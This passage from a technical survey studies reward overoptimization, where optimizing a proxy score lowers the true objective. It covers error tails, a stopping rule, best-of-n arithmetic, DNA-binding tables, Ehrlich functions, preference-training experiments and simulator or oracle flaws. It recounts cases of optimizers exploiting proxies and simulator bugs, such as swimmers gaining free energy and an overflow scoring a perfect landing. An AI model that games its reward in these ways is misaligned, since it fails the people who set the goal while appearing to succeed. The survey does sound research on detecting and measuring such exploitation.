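| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to the starting average |
| Positive | Power law, larger on worse outputs | Falls to its minimum |
| No lower limit | Power law, thicker tail on worse outputs | Falls without limit |

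Gaps in the data are one source of dependent error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a reward model that matches the true reward on features the data cover but may differ from it arbitrarily on others. Suppose the answers in a dataset vary in accuracy but all have about the same length. The data can't show whether length matters, so the reward model might score accuracy plus some multiple of length. It would still pass any test on answers of similar length. If a policy can lengthen answers without affecting their accuracy, the error behaves like independent noise, but if padding displaces accurate content, the error is largest where the true reward is low. The same reward model's errors can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on what the policy can produce.

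### Limits on what a policy can do

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain overoptimization entirely through such limits, without any assumption about tails. They study agents that act over many steps in environments with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Average reward is linear in these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid.

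The true reward and the proxy are then two arrows with an angle between them. Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points 60° north of east. Inside the solid, the steepest path for the proxy runs due east, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. Eventually the path hits a face and has to slide along it. If the face turns the path south-east, each unit then adds 0.71 to the proxy and subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. If the true reward pointed only 30° north of east, each unit after the same turn would still add 0.26 to it.

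This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the proxy is scaled so that its arrow has length 1, and the angle between proxy and truth is known to be at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step lowers no true reward within that angle as long as the proxy gain per unit of distance is at least $\sin\theta$. Below that rate, the step would lower at least one possible true reward. In the example the rate after the turn is 0.71, so a search that allows for a 60° angle should stop at the face ($\sin 60° = 0.87$), while one that can rule out angles above 30° may continue ($\sin 30° = 0.5$).

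The guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the rule may offer no protection. The rule can also sacrifice true reward, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most of them might still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often overoptimization happens in practice. Stopping early prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment.

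For a language model, estimating the distance between two policies in this sense would take a lot of compute and give noisy results, and a good bound on the angle would require some access to the true reward. Researchers can compute both the distance and the bound in a small testbed with an exact oracle.

### A model with five outputs

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy chooses among five outputs, and two different proxies score them:

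| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Output c has the highest true reward. Proxy A is roughly right about the common outputs but overrates the rare outputs d and e. Proxy B is right or nearly right about every output except a, which is worthless and which the starting policy produces half the time. The starting policy's average true reward is 0.3085.

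Under proxy A, the chance that best-of-n returns c is $0.96^n - 0.8^n$, which is the chance that no draw is d or e minus the chance that every draw is a or b. Similar expressions for the other outputs give these averages:

| n | Proxy A score | True reward, selecting with A | True reward, selecting with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
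| 16 | 0.854 | 0.626 | 0.000 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | 0.000 |
| 256 | 0.978 | 0.183 | 0.000 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

With proxy A, the true reward peaks at n = 8. A pool of eight probably contains c, and only 28% of such pools contain d or e. At n = 64 that share is 93%, and with thousands of draws the policy almost always returns e. From n = 87 on, the true reward is below its starting value, which independent error cannot cause. Wahi also calculates the best policies under a KL penalty. As the penalty weakens, their true reward rises to 0.666 and then falls to 0.398 at the weakest penalty he tries.

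Optimizing proxy B brings no initial improvement. The angle between proxy and truth hardly explains the difference, since it is about 69° for A and 73° for B. Light optimization of either proxy would help if the policy started with equal probabilities for all five outputs, just as the agents of Karwowski and colleagues start from random behaviour. But this policy initially produces output a half of the time, and under its starting probabilities proxy B is negatively correlated with the truth. Whether a proxy helps at first therefore depends on the starting policy as well as on the proxy.

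Restricting the optimizer doesn't reliably help either. Wahi restricts the policy to shifting probability along one fixed ranking of the outputs, and only up to a limit. Under proxy A, this helps because the policy can't concentrate on e, and it finishes with a true reward of 0.603. Under proxy B, where the overrated output is already common, the same restriction leads to a true reward of 0.042.

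KL divergence is only a loose guide to how much a proxy's average overestimate will grow. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, the average overestimate can grow by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For proxy A, $M$ is 1 and the KL divergence at n = 8 is 1.11, which gives a bound of 0.75, but the overestimate grew by only 0.10. In a separate example with three outputs, Wahi finds that the average overestimate is lower than the starting policy's for a policy with a KL divergence of 0.28, but higher for one with a divergence of only 0.013.

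Wahi chose the numbers in the five-output model, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. They do show that the result depends heavily on the starting probability of the overrated outputs. Under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, overrating an output by 0.5 multiplies its relative probability by $e^{0.5/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 148 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same exponential sensitivity in general. Even so, some overrated outputs are too improbable for policy training to reach. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for strings of tokens that their reward model overrates. The best one was so improbable that a policy returning it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model and would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. Gradient ascent on a design has no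 such penalty for improbability, so a testbed that samples candidates from a generative model imitates policy training better than one that uses unconstrained gradient ascent.

### What a testbed has to match

These models suggest comparing a testbed with a reward model on four properties before expecting a result to transfer:

- The tail of the error. An exact oracle gives the error on every sampled design. For a reward model, it is usually easy to see only the tail of the score.
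- How the error depends on the truth, including its spread and tail at each level of truth as well as its average. For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares proxy ranks with true utilities inside a fixed pool of candidates. This requires labelled outcomes, which a testbed supplies for free and human raters do not.
- Data coverage, meaning which features vary in the training data and which ones the optimizer can change although the data say nothing about them.
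- The reach of the optimizer, which depends on how probable the overrated outputs are at the start, how hard the optimizer searches, and what trade-offs limit the outputs it can produce.

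## Design problems whose true objective is known exactly

To compare a testbed with a reward model on these properties, researchers need the true score of any design an optimizer might reach. They can get it without a simulator or a learned approximation by measuring every design in a small space or by defining the objective with a formula.

### Tables of every short DNA sequence

Transcription factors are proteins that turn genes up or down by binding to short stretches of DNA. Trabucco and colleagues built two of the Design-Bench tasks from measurements of this binding. In TF Bind 8, a design is a sequence of eight DNA letters, and its score is how strongly one human transcription factor, SIX6, binds to it. TF Bind 10 uses ten letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 65,536 sequences of length eight and 1,048,576 of length ten, few enough that the benchmark has a measured score for every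 one, which the oracle looks up.

(The Design-Bench paper prints 65,792 for the shorter task. The extra 256 probably come from the fact that DNA has two strands. Reading a binding site on the opposite strand gives a different sequence but the same site. *The architecture of an empirical genotype‐phenotype map* counts 32,896 distinct sites of length eight, of which 256 read the same on both strands. Doubling 32,896 gives 65,792, which counts those 256 twice.)

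The measurements behind such tables come from microarrays. *Punctuated evolution and transitional hybrid network in an ancestral cell cycle of fungi* describes arrays of tens of thousands of synthetic DNA strands that together contain every ten-letter sequence exactly once. Each eight-letter sequence therefore appears at least 16 times, and researchers combine the readings into an enrichment score between −0.5 and 0.5. The score is based on ranks and is itself a proxy for binding strength. Stanton and colleagues add that nobody can fully verify a table like this without repeating the whole experiment. Neither limitation matters much for research on overoptimization, because researchers train the surrogate on the same measurements they later use to score its designs.

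With a complete table, we can run the surrogate on every sequence and read off its error everywhere, including the tail of the error and how it varies with the true score. Best-of-n needs no sampling either. Sort all $N$ sequences by predicted score, with rank 1 the lowest. If the starting policy draws sequences uniformly, best-of-n returns the sequence at rank $r$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

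Multiplying these probabilities by the true scores and summing the products gives the exact expected true score for any n. One pass through the table also finds the sequence with the highest surrogate score, so researchers can tell whether a poor result came from a bad surrogate or from a search that failed to find that sequence.

### What the tables leave out

TF Bind 8, as set up in Design-Bench, is a weak test of overoptimization. According to the appendix of the Design-Bench paper, the training set is the lower-scoring half of all sequences, so every unseen sequence scores at least as well as the best training sequence. A method can therefore beat the training data just by proposing a sequence outside it. Each method also submits 128 candidates and gets credit for the best. Among 128 random draws from the whole space, the best would on average rank in the top 0.8%.

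The best training sequence scores 0.439 on a scale where 1 is the best sequence in the table. Plain gradient ascent reaches 0.977, and the weakest of the ten methods tested reaches 0.798. TF Bind 10 leaves more room for improvement, since its best training sequence scores 0.467 and gradient ascent reaches only 0.657. Conservative objective models score highest there at 0.730, but their standard deviation over eight runs is 0.136, so the lead may be due to chance. Reporting only the best of 128 candidates also hides overrated designs, because the other 127 could be worthless without affecting the result.

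A different training set and a different metric would fix these faults, but other limits come from the space itself. The true scores lie in a narrow range, a surrogate's error over 65,536 sequences has a maximum, and selection can go no further than the single top-rated sequence, so the theorems about ever stricter selection don't apply. From a uniform starting policy, the KL divergence can't exceed $\ln 65{,}536$, or about 11.1. Gao and colleagues pushed best-of-n roughly that far, but this setup can't be used to study larger divergences.

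Short DNA also has no invalid designs, since any eight letters make a molecule that someone can synthesize and measure. A sequence of length eight has 24 neighbours that differ from it in one letter and 252 that differ in two, so when half of all possible sequences are in the training set, most unseen sequences are probably close to a seen one. By contrast, the overrated proteins discussed earlier came from a huge space of which the data cover only a tiny part.

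### How an Ehrlich function scores a sequence

Nobody can measure every sequence in a space that large, but a formula can score any of them. Ehrlich functions, which Stanton and colleagues named after the immunologist Paul Ehrlich, imitate the task of improving an antibody. Each function combines a rule about which sequences are possible with a set of patterns that a good sequence contains.

The rule comes from a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each letter following each other letter. Some entries are zero. A sequence is feasible if none of its adjacent pairs has probability zero:

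$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : A[x_{i-1}, x_i] > 0 \text{ for every } i \geq 2\}$$

Infeasible sequences represent proteins that a cell can't produce or that don't fold, so a laboratory would have nothing to measure. Real proteins follow no such simple rule, but the matrix reproduces the fact that a long enough random sequence is almost certainly infeasible.

The patterns are $c$ spaced motifs, each with $k$ letters. A motif specifies the letters $m_1, \dots, m_k$ and their offsets $s_1, \dots, s_k$ from its starting point. It may start anywhere in the sequence, much as different antibodies can present the same binding surface from different positions. The function finds the place where the most letters match and rounds the matching fraction down to one of $q$ equal steps:

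$$h_q(x, m, s) = \frac{1}{q} \max_{\ell} \left\lfloor \frac{q}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[x_{\ell + s_j} = m_j] \right\rfloor$$

The number $q$ is called the quantization. For a motif of four letters with three in place, $q = 4$ gives 0.75, $q = 2$ gives 0.5 and $q = 1$ gives 0. The final score multiplies the results for all the motifs:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \prod_{i=1}^{c} h_q(x, m^{(i)}, s^{(i)}) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{F} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

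Because the score is the product of the credits for each motif, the value of completing one motif depends on the state of the others, and a single motif with no credit makes the whole score zero. Biologists call this kind of interaction between mutations epistasis.

The best possible score is 1, and the construction guarantees that some feasible sequence reaches it. Stanton and colleagues draw one feasible string of $c \times k$ letters from the transition matrix and cut it into the motifs. They limit the offsets so that all the motifs fit end to end, and they always allow a letter to follow itself. A sequence that places the motifs in order and fills each gap by repeating the letter before it is therefore feasible and scores 1.

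### A worked example

Stanton and colleagues illustrate the construction with four letters, which we can call W, X, Y and Z, and sequences of length eight. The example therefore has 65,536 sequences, exactly as many as TF Bind 8. The transition matrix sets the chance of each next letter:

| Current letter | Next is W | Next is X | Next is Y | Next is Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 66% | 0 | 4% | 30% |
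| X | 15% | 34% | 51% | 0 |
| Y | 44% | 3% | 8% | 45% |
| Z | 0 | 55% | 9% | 36% |

The zeros forbid the pairs WX, XZ and ZW. The feasible string WZXY gives two motifs of length two: a W with a Z three places later, and an X with a Y two places later. With $q = 2$, each motif scores 0, 1/2 or 1.

| Sequence | W, then Z three places later | X, then Y two places later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWWZXXYY | 1 | 1 | 1 |
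| WWWYXXYY | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| WWWWYYYY | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| WWWWWWWW | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| WWWXXXYY | – | – | −∞ |

The second and last sequences each differ from the perfect one by a single letter. Of the 24 possible single-letter changes to the perfect sequence, twelve leave the score at 1, three halve it, and nine create a forbidden pair.

The example is small enough to count completely, if we require a motif to fit inside the sequence:

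| True score | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 770 |
| 1/2 | 7,248 |
| 1/4 | 7,003 |
| 0 | 1,876 |
| −∞ | 48,639 |

### What low-scoring data can't teach

Suppose we turn this into an offline design problem by training a surrogate on all 8,879 feasible sequences that score 0 or 1/4. These make up more than half of the feasible space, but they are misleading about how the motifs affect the score. A sequence with one complete motif scores at least 1/2 unless the other motif earns nothing, so the only training sequences with a complete motif are ones that score 0. There are 1,348 of these. The other 7,531 training sequences have no complete motif and average 0.23.

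A surrogate that fits the data well will therefore predict that completing a motif lowers the score. Across all feasible sequences, completing a motif is instead associated with higher scores, and sequences with a complete motif average 0.47. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the error comes from selecting the data by score. Someone who knew the formula could still work out the motifs from the low scores, for instance from the positions where a lone W earns credit, but a general-purpose network doesn't start with the formula.

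If the cutoff is raised to 1/2, the training set contains thousands of sequences in which one complete motif doubles the score, and a surrogate may be able to combine the two motifs, as in the earlier example of $-x^2 - y^2$. Lowering $q$ to 1 instead gives every sequence without both motifs a score of 0, so the low-scoring data are all zeros and a surrogate can learn nothing about the motifs from them. An experimenter can therefore use the cutoff and the quantization to control how much the data reveal about better designs, which nobody can do with human preferences.

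Feasibility is harder for a surrogate to learn, because laboratories have no measurements of proteins that they couldn't make. As a result, overoptimization can occur even if the surrogate predicts every feasible sequence perfectly. For example, a surrogate trained only on feasible sequences might apply the same motif rule to infeasible ones. It would then give its top score of 1 to 3,345 sequences, of which only 770 are feasible. If infeasible sequences count as 0, a random pick from these 3,345 sequences has an average true score of 0.23, whereas a random feasible sequence has an average predicted and true score of 0.36.

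The pair WX never occurs among the more than 62,000 adjacent pairs in the training set, a warning that the scores don't contain. A generative model of the training sequences would learn this, but a model that only predicts scores isn't trained to.

How far the mistake lowers a policy's average true score depends on what replaces minus infinity. If infeasible outputs scored minus infinity, one in a million would make the average infinitely bad, so experimenters substitute a finite number. *Generative Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses −1, which would lower the average of 0.23 to −0.54. With 0, an infeasible sequence scores no worse than a feasible one that lacks a motif. Anyone who compares remedies on these functions should report the choice, because it determines the size of the largest errors.

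### Making the problem harder

To see what makes an Ehrlich function difficult, Stanton and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm on many variants. The algorithm keeps the best sequences in a population, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. Each generation had a million sequences, and the top hundred survived. The algorithm queried the true function rather than a surrogate, so these experiments measure only the difficulty of the search.

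Stanton and colleagues started with sequences of length 256 containing four motifs of four letters each, then changed one parameter at a time. More or longer motifs made the problem harder. Longer sequences also made it harder up to a point, then made it easier. They conjecture that medium-length sequences offer many positions to change but still little room to keep the motifs from clashing.

Quantization had the largest effect. With motifs of eight letters, performance dropped clearly when $q$ went from 8 to 4 and collapsed at 2. The genetic algorithm typically changes one or two letters at a time, but at $q = 2$ the credit for a motif rises only with every fourth correct letter, so an improvement may require four specific changes at once. With a 20-letter alphabet, the probability that a mutant has four particular changes is about $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$. The algorithm solved easy functions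 quickly but had not solved some harder ones after more than 500 million evaluations.

More aggressive mutation helped only partly. The best settings from the large tuning run mentioned earlier changed about 3.7 letters per sequence instead of one. They beat the original settings on most random seeds but made almost no difference on others. They also produced far more infeasible sequences, which wasted most of the evaluations. A good generative model might make large changes while keeping the sequences feasible. Stanton and colleagues proposed the functions partly to test this.

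In a later version, completing more of a motif can lower the score. Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, pass each motif's result $h$ through $g(h) = ah^3 - ah^2 + h$ before multiplying. At $a = 4$, a motif scores 0.06 when it is a quarter complete, 0 when half complete and 0.19 when three-quarters complete, so an optimizer that improves the sequence letter by letter would have to accept a lower score along the way. Chen and colleagues left nonzero values of $a$ for future work and set $a = 0$ in their experiments, which gives the original function.

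They also checked whether optimizer settings rank similarly on Ehrlich functions and on real biological data. They ran 64 settings of the genetic algorithm on two small Ehrlich functions and on three lookup tables of real measurements, then compared the rankings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, and for TF Bind 8 they were 0.75 and 0.89. So a setting that does well on an Ehrlich function tends to do well on measured DNA and proteins. However, all 64 settings belong to one algorithm. That algorithm also queried the true scores, so the correlations are not evidence that surrogates make the same errors on both kinds of problem.

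The functions also lack the measurement noise and competing objectives found in real data. Stanton and colleagues left these out because they don't fundamentally change the search. But they do affect a surrogate, which without noise learns from perfect scores and fails only where data are missing. An experimenter who wants to study regressional Goodhart has to add noise to the scores, and can then choose how heavy its tail is and how it depends on the true score.

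### Preference learning with exact scores

Chen and colleagues' work on Ehrlich functions is the closest to language model training. They present the functions as tests of preference learning as well as of optimizers, because researchers can use the exact score to check what a model has learned from a comparison between two outputs.

The researchers first asked existing models to solve the problem directly. In January 2025 they gave OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking a complete description of one function, including the transition matrix and the motifs, and collected eight answers. They measured regret, which is 1 minus the true score. Gemini's best answer had a regret of 0 and o1's best had a regret of 0.9375, but most answers were infeasible or scored close to zero. Both models are long out of date, so this result matters less than the training experiments.

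Those experiments used a procedure called LLOME, for "Language Model Optimization with Margin Expectation". It works as follows:

1. A genetic algorithm runs for ten rounds and produces an initial set of scored sequences.
2. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters trains on pairs from this set. The input is one sequence and the desired output is a similar sequence with a higher score, differing in at most a quarter of its positions.
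3. The trained model edits the 200 best sequences again and again. At each step it produces several versions and continues from the one to which it assigns the highest likelihood. It sees no true scores at this stage.
4. A filter reduces the results to 2,000 candidates, the oracle scores them, and the procedure returns to step 2 with the new data, for up to ten rounds.

LLOME is not strictly offline, because the oracle scores new candidates between rounds. The published filter also limits the share of infeasible candidates before the oracle scores them, which requires some knowledge of the true function. Within step 3, though, the model's own likelihood is the only score for its edits, so it serves as the proxy.

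Chen and colleagues compared several ways of doing the training in step 2. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the better sequence in each pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also sees a third sequence that is no better than the input, and learns to prefer the improved one to it. Neither method uses the size of the improvement. Their own method, MargE, does, through the reward

$$r(x, y) = \max(f(y) - f(x),\, 0)$$

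where $x$ is the input and $y$ the edited sequence. MargE trains the model $\pi$ towards a target policy $\pi^*$ whose probabilities are proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, while limiting the distance from a reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The second term reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty. It averages over the reference model's outputs, so it penalizes the new model for assigning low probability to sequences that the reference model would produce. It penalizes the new model much less for producing a good sequence that was unlikely under the reference model. This is meant to keep the model exploring, which matters when more rounds will follow.

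The methods differed mainly on the two functions of medium difficulty. All of them found the optimum of the easy function quickly and made almost no progress on the hard one. MargE did best on the medium function with sequences of length 32. LaMBO-2, a specialized protein optimizer with about 0.01% as many parameters, did best on the one with sequences of length 128.

DPO did worst of the three main training methods. On the shorter medium function, its average reward was significantly lower than that of supervised fine-tuning or MargE, although the best single rewards were similar. More scored data did not make its outputs more varied or more often feasible. Some runs ended early because the model no longer produced enough distinct sequences to start the next round. During training, the likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected sequences kept falling, so the probability must have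 moved to sequences outside the training data. Chen and colleagues think some of that probability went to infeasible sequences, since the share of infeasible sequences rose from round to round.

They describe this as mode collapse and overoptimization. The evidence for collapse is direct. Direct evidence for overoptimization, in the sense used here, would be a proxy rising while the true score falls, and they don't plot such a curve for DPO. The closest evidence comes from their tuning runs, where many DPO models reached a low validation loss, which training is supposed to lower, while writing sequences in the wrong format. They also tuned each method only on data from the first round, so different settings might have kept DPO stable for longer.

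The models that did well show a clearer sign of Goodhart's law. After supervised fine-tuning or MargE, sequences with a higher likelihood generally had lower regret, so choosing candidates by likelihood was sensible. But above a likelihood of 0.7 the relationship reversed, and more likely sequences earned smaller rewards. When Chen and colleagues used the oracle to choose candidates instead, they found better ones. They suspect that the models become miscalibrated as their outputs move away from the training data.

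A simpler possibility is that the model confidently returns its input almost unchanged. This would give a high likelihood but a reward near zero, because the reward measures improvement over the input. It is easy to check with an exact oracle, by plotting likelihood against the output's true score separately for small and large edits. Edit size clearly matters for feasibility. When a model changed more than 30% of the positions, fewer than 20% of its outputs were feasible, and it had never trained on changes of more than 25%.

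Chen and colleagues also tested when training needs to start using the size of an improvement. They kept the total at ten rounds and varied how many used supervised fine-tuning before switching to MargE. Only the schedule with one round of fine-tuning and nine of MargE found the optimum, and switching halfway did worst. A version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, used the same rewards as MargE but levelled off early. Rewards that reflect the size of an improvement therefore help, but how training uses them also matters.

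Human raters who provide data for reward models usually say which of two answers they prefer, but not by how much. That missing information can't be the only reason DPO failed, because supervised fine-tuning lacked it too and did considerably better. An experimenter could use an Ehrlich function to isolate the effect of this information by training one method on the same pairs twice, once with the size of each improvement and once without.

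Other researchers still use Ehrlich functions, mostly to compare optimizers. *Active Flow Matching* (2026) reports regret on sequences of length 32 and 64. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) uses length 256 with four motifs of eight letters, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also tests its method on the functions. The first two papers give the optimizer true scores between batches, as LLOME does. Kim and colleagues call the functions a promising direction for offline design, but there still seems to be no strictly offline study of overoptimization on them.

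Such a study would need few new components. The transition matrix can serve as the starting policy, because it generates only feasible sequences and gives the exact probability of each. In the worked example, a sequence that begins with W has about a one in a thousand chance of being WWWZXXYY. An experimenter could fit a surrogate to a random sample of low-scoring sequences and then optimize the policy against that surrogate, either with best-of-n sampling or under a KL penalty.

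## Simulators and learned oracles as stand-ins for the truth

Nobody has a formula for how fast a robot will run or the temperature at which a new compound will superconduct, and no laboratory can measure every possible robot or compound. Testbeds of this kind therefore need a stand-in for the true objective. Design-Bench contains several sorts of stand-in, and researchers still use it. In September 2026, *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* used five of Design-Bench's eight tasks to compare 25 methods.

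### Eight tasks and their oracles

Trabucco and colleagues took their tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science, robotics and machine learning:

| Task | What a design is | Scored designs | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 8 DNA letters | 65,536 | Table of measurements |
| TF Bind 10 | 10 DNA letters | 1,048,576 | Table of measurements |
| Ant | 60 numbers describing a four-legged robot's limbs | 25,009 | Physics simulator |
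| D'Kitty | 56 numbers describing another four-legged robot | 25,009 | Physics simulator |
| Hopper | 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot | 3,200 | Physics simulator |
| NAS | Filter sizes and activation functions for a 32-layer image classifier | 2,440 | Training and testing the network |
| Superconductor | Amounts of 86 chemical elements | 21,263 | Random forest |
| ChEMBL | A molecule written in up to 31 symbols | 1,093 | Random forest |

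Trabucco and colleagues call the first six oracles "exact". This means that the function that scores the final designs also produced the training scores, not that a simulated Ant moves exactly like a physical robot. If the surrogate predicts a fast robot and the simulated robot is slow, researchers can measure the surrogate's error on the quantity it learned to predict. In the last two tasks, the training scores come from laboratory measurements, but the final scores come from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

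An exact oracle can still be noisy. An Ant or D'Kitty score averages 16 short simulations, but a Hopper score comes from a single run. For NAS (neural architecture search), the oracle trains the proposed network on small photographs and measures its accuracy on new ones. Training is partly random, so the same design could score differently a second time, and Kim and colleagues warn that this noise can hide real improvements. NAS is also the only task for which Trabucco and colleagues needed more than a modest amount of computing.

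The oracles for the two walking robots, Ant and D'Kitty, include a learned controller, because a body can't walk without one. Trabucco and colleagues trained one neural network per robot to control any body. They trained it on random variations of the standard body, with a standard deviation of 0.03 of the design range for Ant and 0.01 for D'Kitty. When they collected the dataset, they started from bodies that varied more, with standard deviations of 0.075 and 0.1. An unusual body may therefore score badly because the controller never learned to use it. This doesn't harm research on surrogates, since the same controller is used to score the training data and the final designs, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which body is best.

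### Flaws in simulators

A simulator is itself a proxy for the physical world, and a search that can query it freely tends to find its errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects cases from many research groups. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual swimmers in a simulator that computed motion in small time steps. Each step introduced a small error, and rapid movements made these errors add up, so some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy and impossible speed. In another, an evolutionary search for a system to brake landing aircraft found that a large enough force overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing.

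Some of the cases involve no bug. Sims also rewarded creatures for moving fast on land and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The simulator modeled the fall correctly, but the reward was flawed.

A testbed treats its simulator as correct by definition, so a design that exploits a simulator bug counts as a success. An offline search has less opportunity to find such bugs because it queries only the surrogate, but the training data can introduce them. Trabucco and colleagues built the Ant and D'Kitty datasets by running CMA-ES directly on the simulator. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that samples designs from a normal distribution and repeatedly shifts the distribution towards the best ones. If one of those runs found a bug, the training data may include milder versions of the robot bodies that exploit it, and may lead the surrogate to favour such bodies. A testbed built on a simulator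 can measure the surrogate's error, but measuring the simulator's error would require a physical robot.

### Oracles that are learned models

Learned oracles are common. In the review by Kim and colleagues, 12 of the 20 scientific design tasks have one, and the review lists inaccurate oracles as the first limitation of such tasks. Trabucco and colleagues argue that learned oracles are a worthwhile trade-off, because benchmarks would otherwise have to leave out every problem that needs a laboratory, and those are the problems offline design is for. They add that their oracles learned from more data than the competing methods receive, including better designs, and so are more likely to score an improved design correctly.

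The usual evidence for an oracle's quality is the rank correlation between its predictions and measurements held out from training, which is about 0.92 for the Superconductor forest and 0.71 for the ChEMBL one. Trabucco and colleagues chose this ChEMBL assay for its high correlation, as most others were below 0.5. If predictions and measurements were jointly normal, these correlations would mean that the oracles account for about 86% and 53% of the variation in the measurements. But the held-out designs resemble the training designs, so the correlations describe accuracy on known materials and molecules, whereas a search that exploits a surrogate moves to designs unlike them.

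Using a random forest as the oracle makes this worse. Each tree sorts designs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the formula contains more than two atoms of copper, and predicts the average measurement of the training designs with the same answers. The forest therefore can't predict a temperature above the highest in its data, about 185 kelvin, so it would underestimate any material that broke this record. It also predicts temperatures for impossible formulas. A design is just 86 real numbers, so a search could propose a negative number of atoms, and the oracle would still return a temperature averaged from real materials.

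(The same property casts doubt on the published ChEMBL results. On a scale where 0 is the lowest measurement in the full dataset, nine of the ten methods have a median score of about −1.8. A random forest trained on that dataset can't predict anything below 0, so either the oracle or the scale must differ from the published description.)

Oracle errors would matter less if they were unrelated to the surrogate's errors. Suppose that true values and surrogate errors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Designs with a surrogate score of 4 then have an average true value of 2 and an average surrogate error of 2. Suppose a learned oracle also scores these designs, and its errors are normal, independent of the true values, and have half the standard deviation of the surrogate's. The oracle's average score is 2, which is correct, if its errors are unrelated to the surrogate's,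 but 2.8 if the correlation between them is 0.8.

So two methods could produce equally good designs but score 2 and 2.8, because one of them makes the same mistakes as the oracle. The testbed would also understate overoptimization, since the measured gap between surrogate and oracle would be 1.2 when the real overestimate is 2. Correlated errors are likely in practice because the oracle's training data include the designs that the surrogate learned from, and neither model has data on materials that nobody has made.

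A learned oracle can also fail by giving nearly the same score to designs of different quality. Trabucco and colleagues tried a task based on green fluorescent protein, with a neural network as the oracle for brightness. Eight of the ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865, so they left the task out of the benchmark. Only laboratory measurements could show whether the eight methods found equally bright proteins or the network gave the same score to proteins that differ a lot in brightness.

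### Checking one learned model with another

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) devised a test for errors of this kind in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*. They split data on molecules' activity against a given protein into two halves, trained a random forest on the first half, and used its score as the objective for molecule generators. Two other forests served as controls and had no influence on the search. One was trained on the same half with a different random seed, to detect exploitation of quirks in a single fit. The other was trained on the held-back half, so it could also detect errors due to the particular molecules in the first half. As the generators ran, the objective score rose and the control scores lagged behind.

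Control models need no new measurements, so a chemist can use them in a real project where no oracle exists. But the control model is also learned, and both halves of the data come from the same pool of known molecules. If a generator proposes a molecule unlike any in the pool, the forests may all be wrong in the same direction. A large gap between their scores is a clear warning, but a small gap is only weak reassurance because the gap doesn't show errors the forests share.

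In *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto disputed this diagnosis. They found a similar gap among high-scoring molecules in the original data, before any generator had run, and better predictive models removed the problem. If they are right, much of the gap is regressional Goodhart, which affects the top scorers in any pool, even one made up entirely of ordinary molecules.

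### The best of 128 candidates

All eight Design-Bench tasks use the scoring rule described for TF Bind 8, which scores a method by the best of its 128 candidates. The published results average this score over eight runs. Trabucco and colleagues adopted the rule because it is very hard to produce a single excellent design from offline data alone. The rule suits a laboratory that can test 128 proteins and needs only one to work.

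Scoring a method by the best of its 128 candidates hides too much for research on overoptimization. If only 1% of a method's candidates were good, a batch of 128 would still contain a good one 72% of the time. The Design-Bench paper's appendix also reports the median of the 128, which differs widely from the best on Ant. Ant scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best of the 25,009 bodies in the full dataset, and the best training design scores 0.565.

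| Method on Ant | Best of 128 | Median of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 1.21 | −0.05 |
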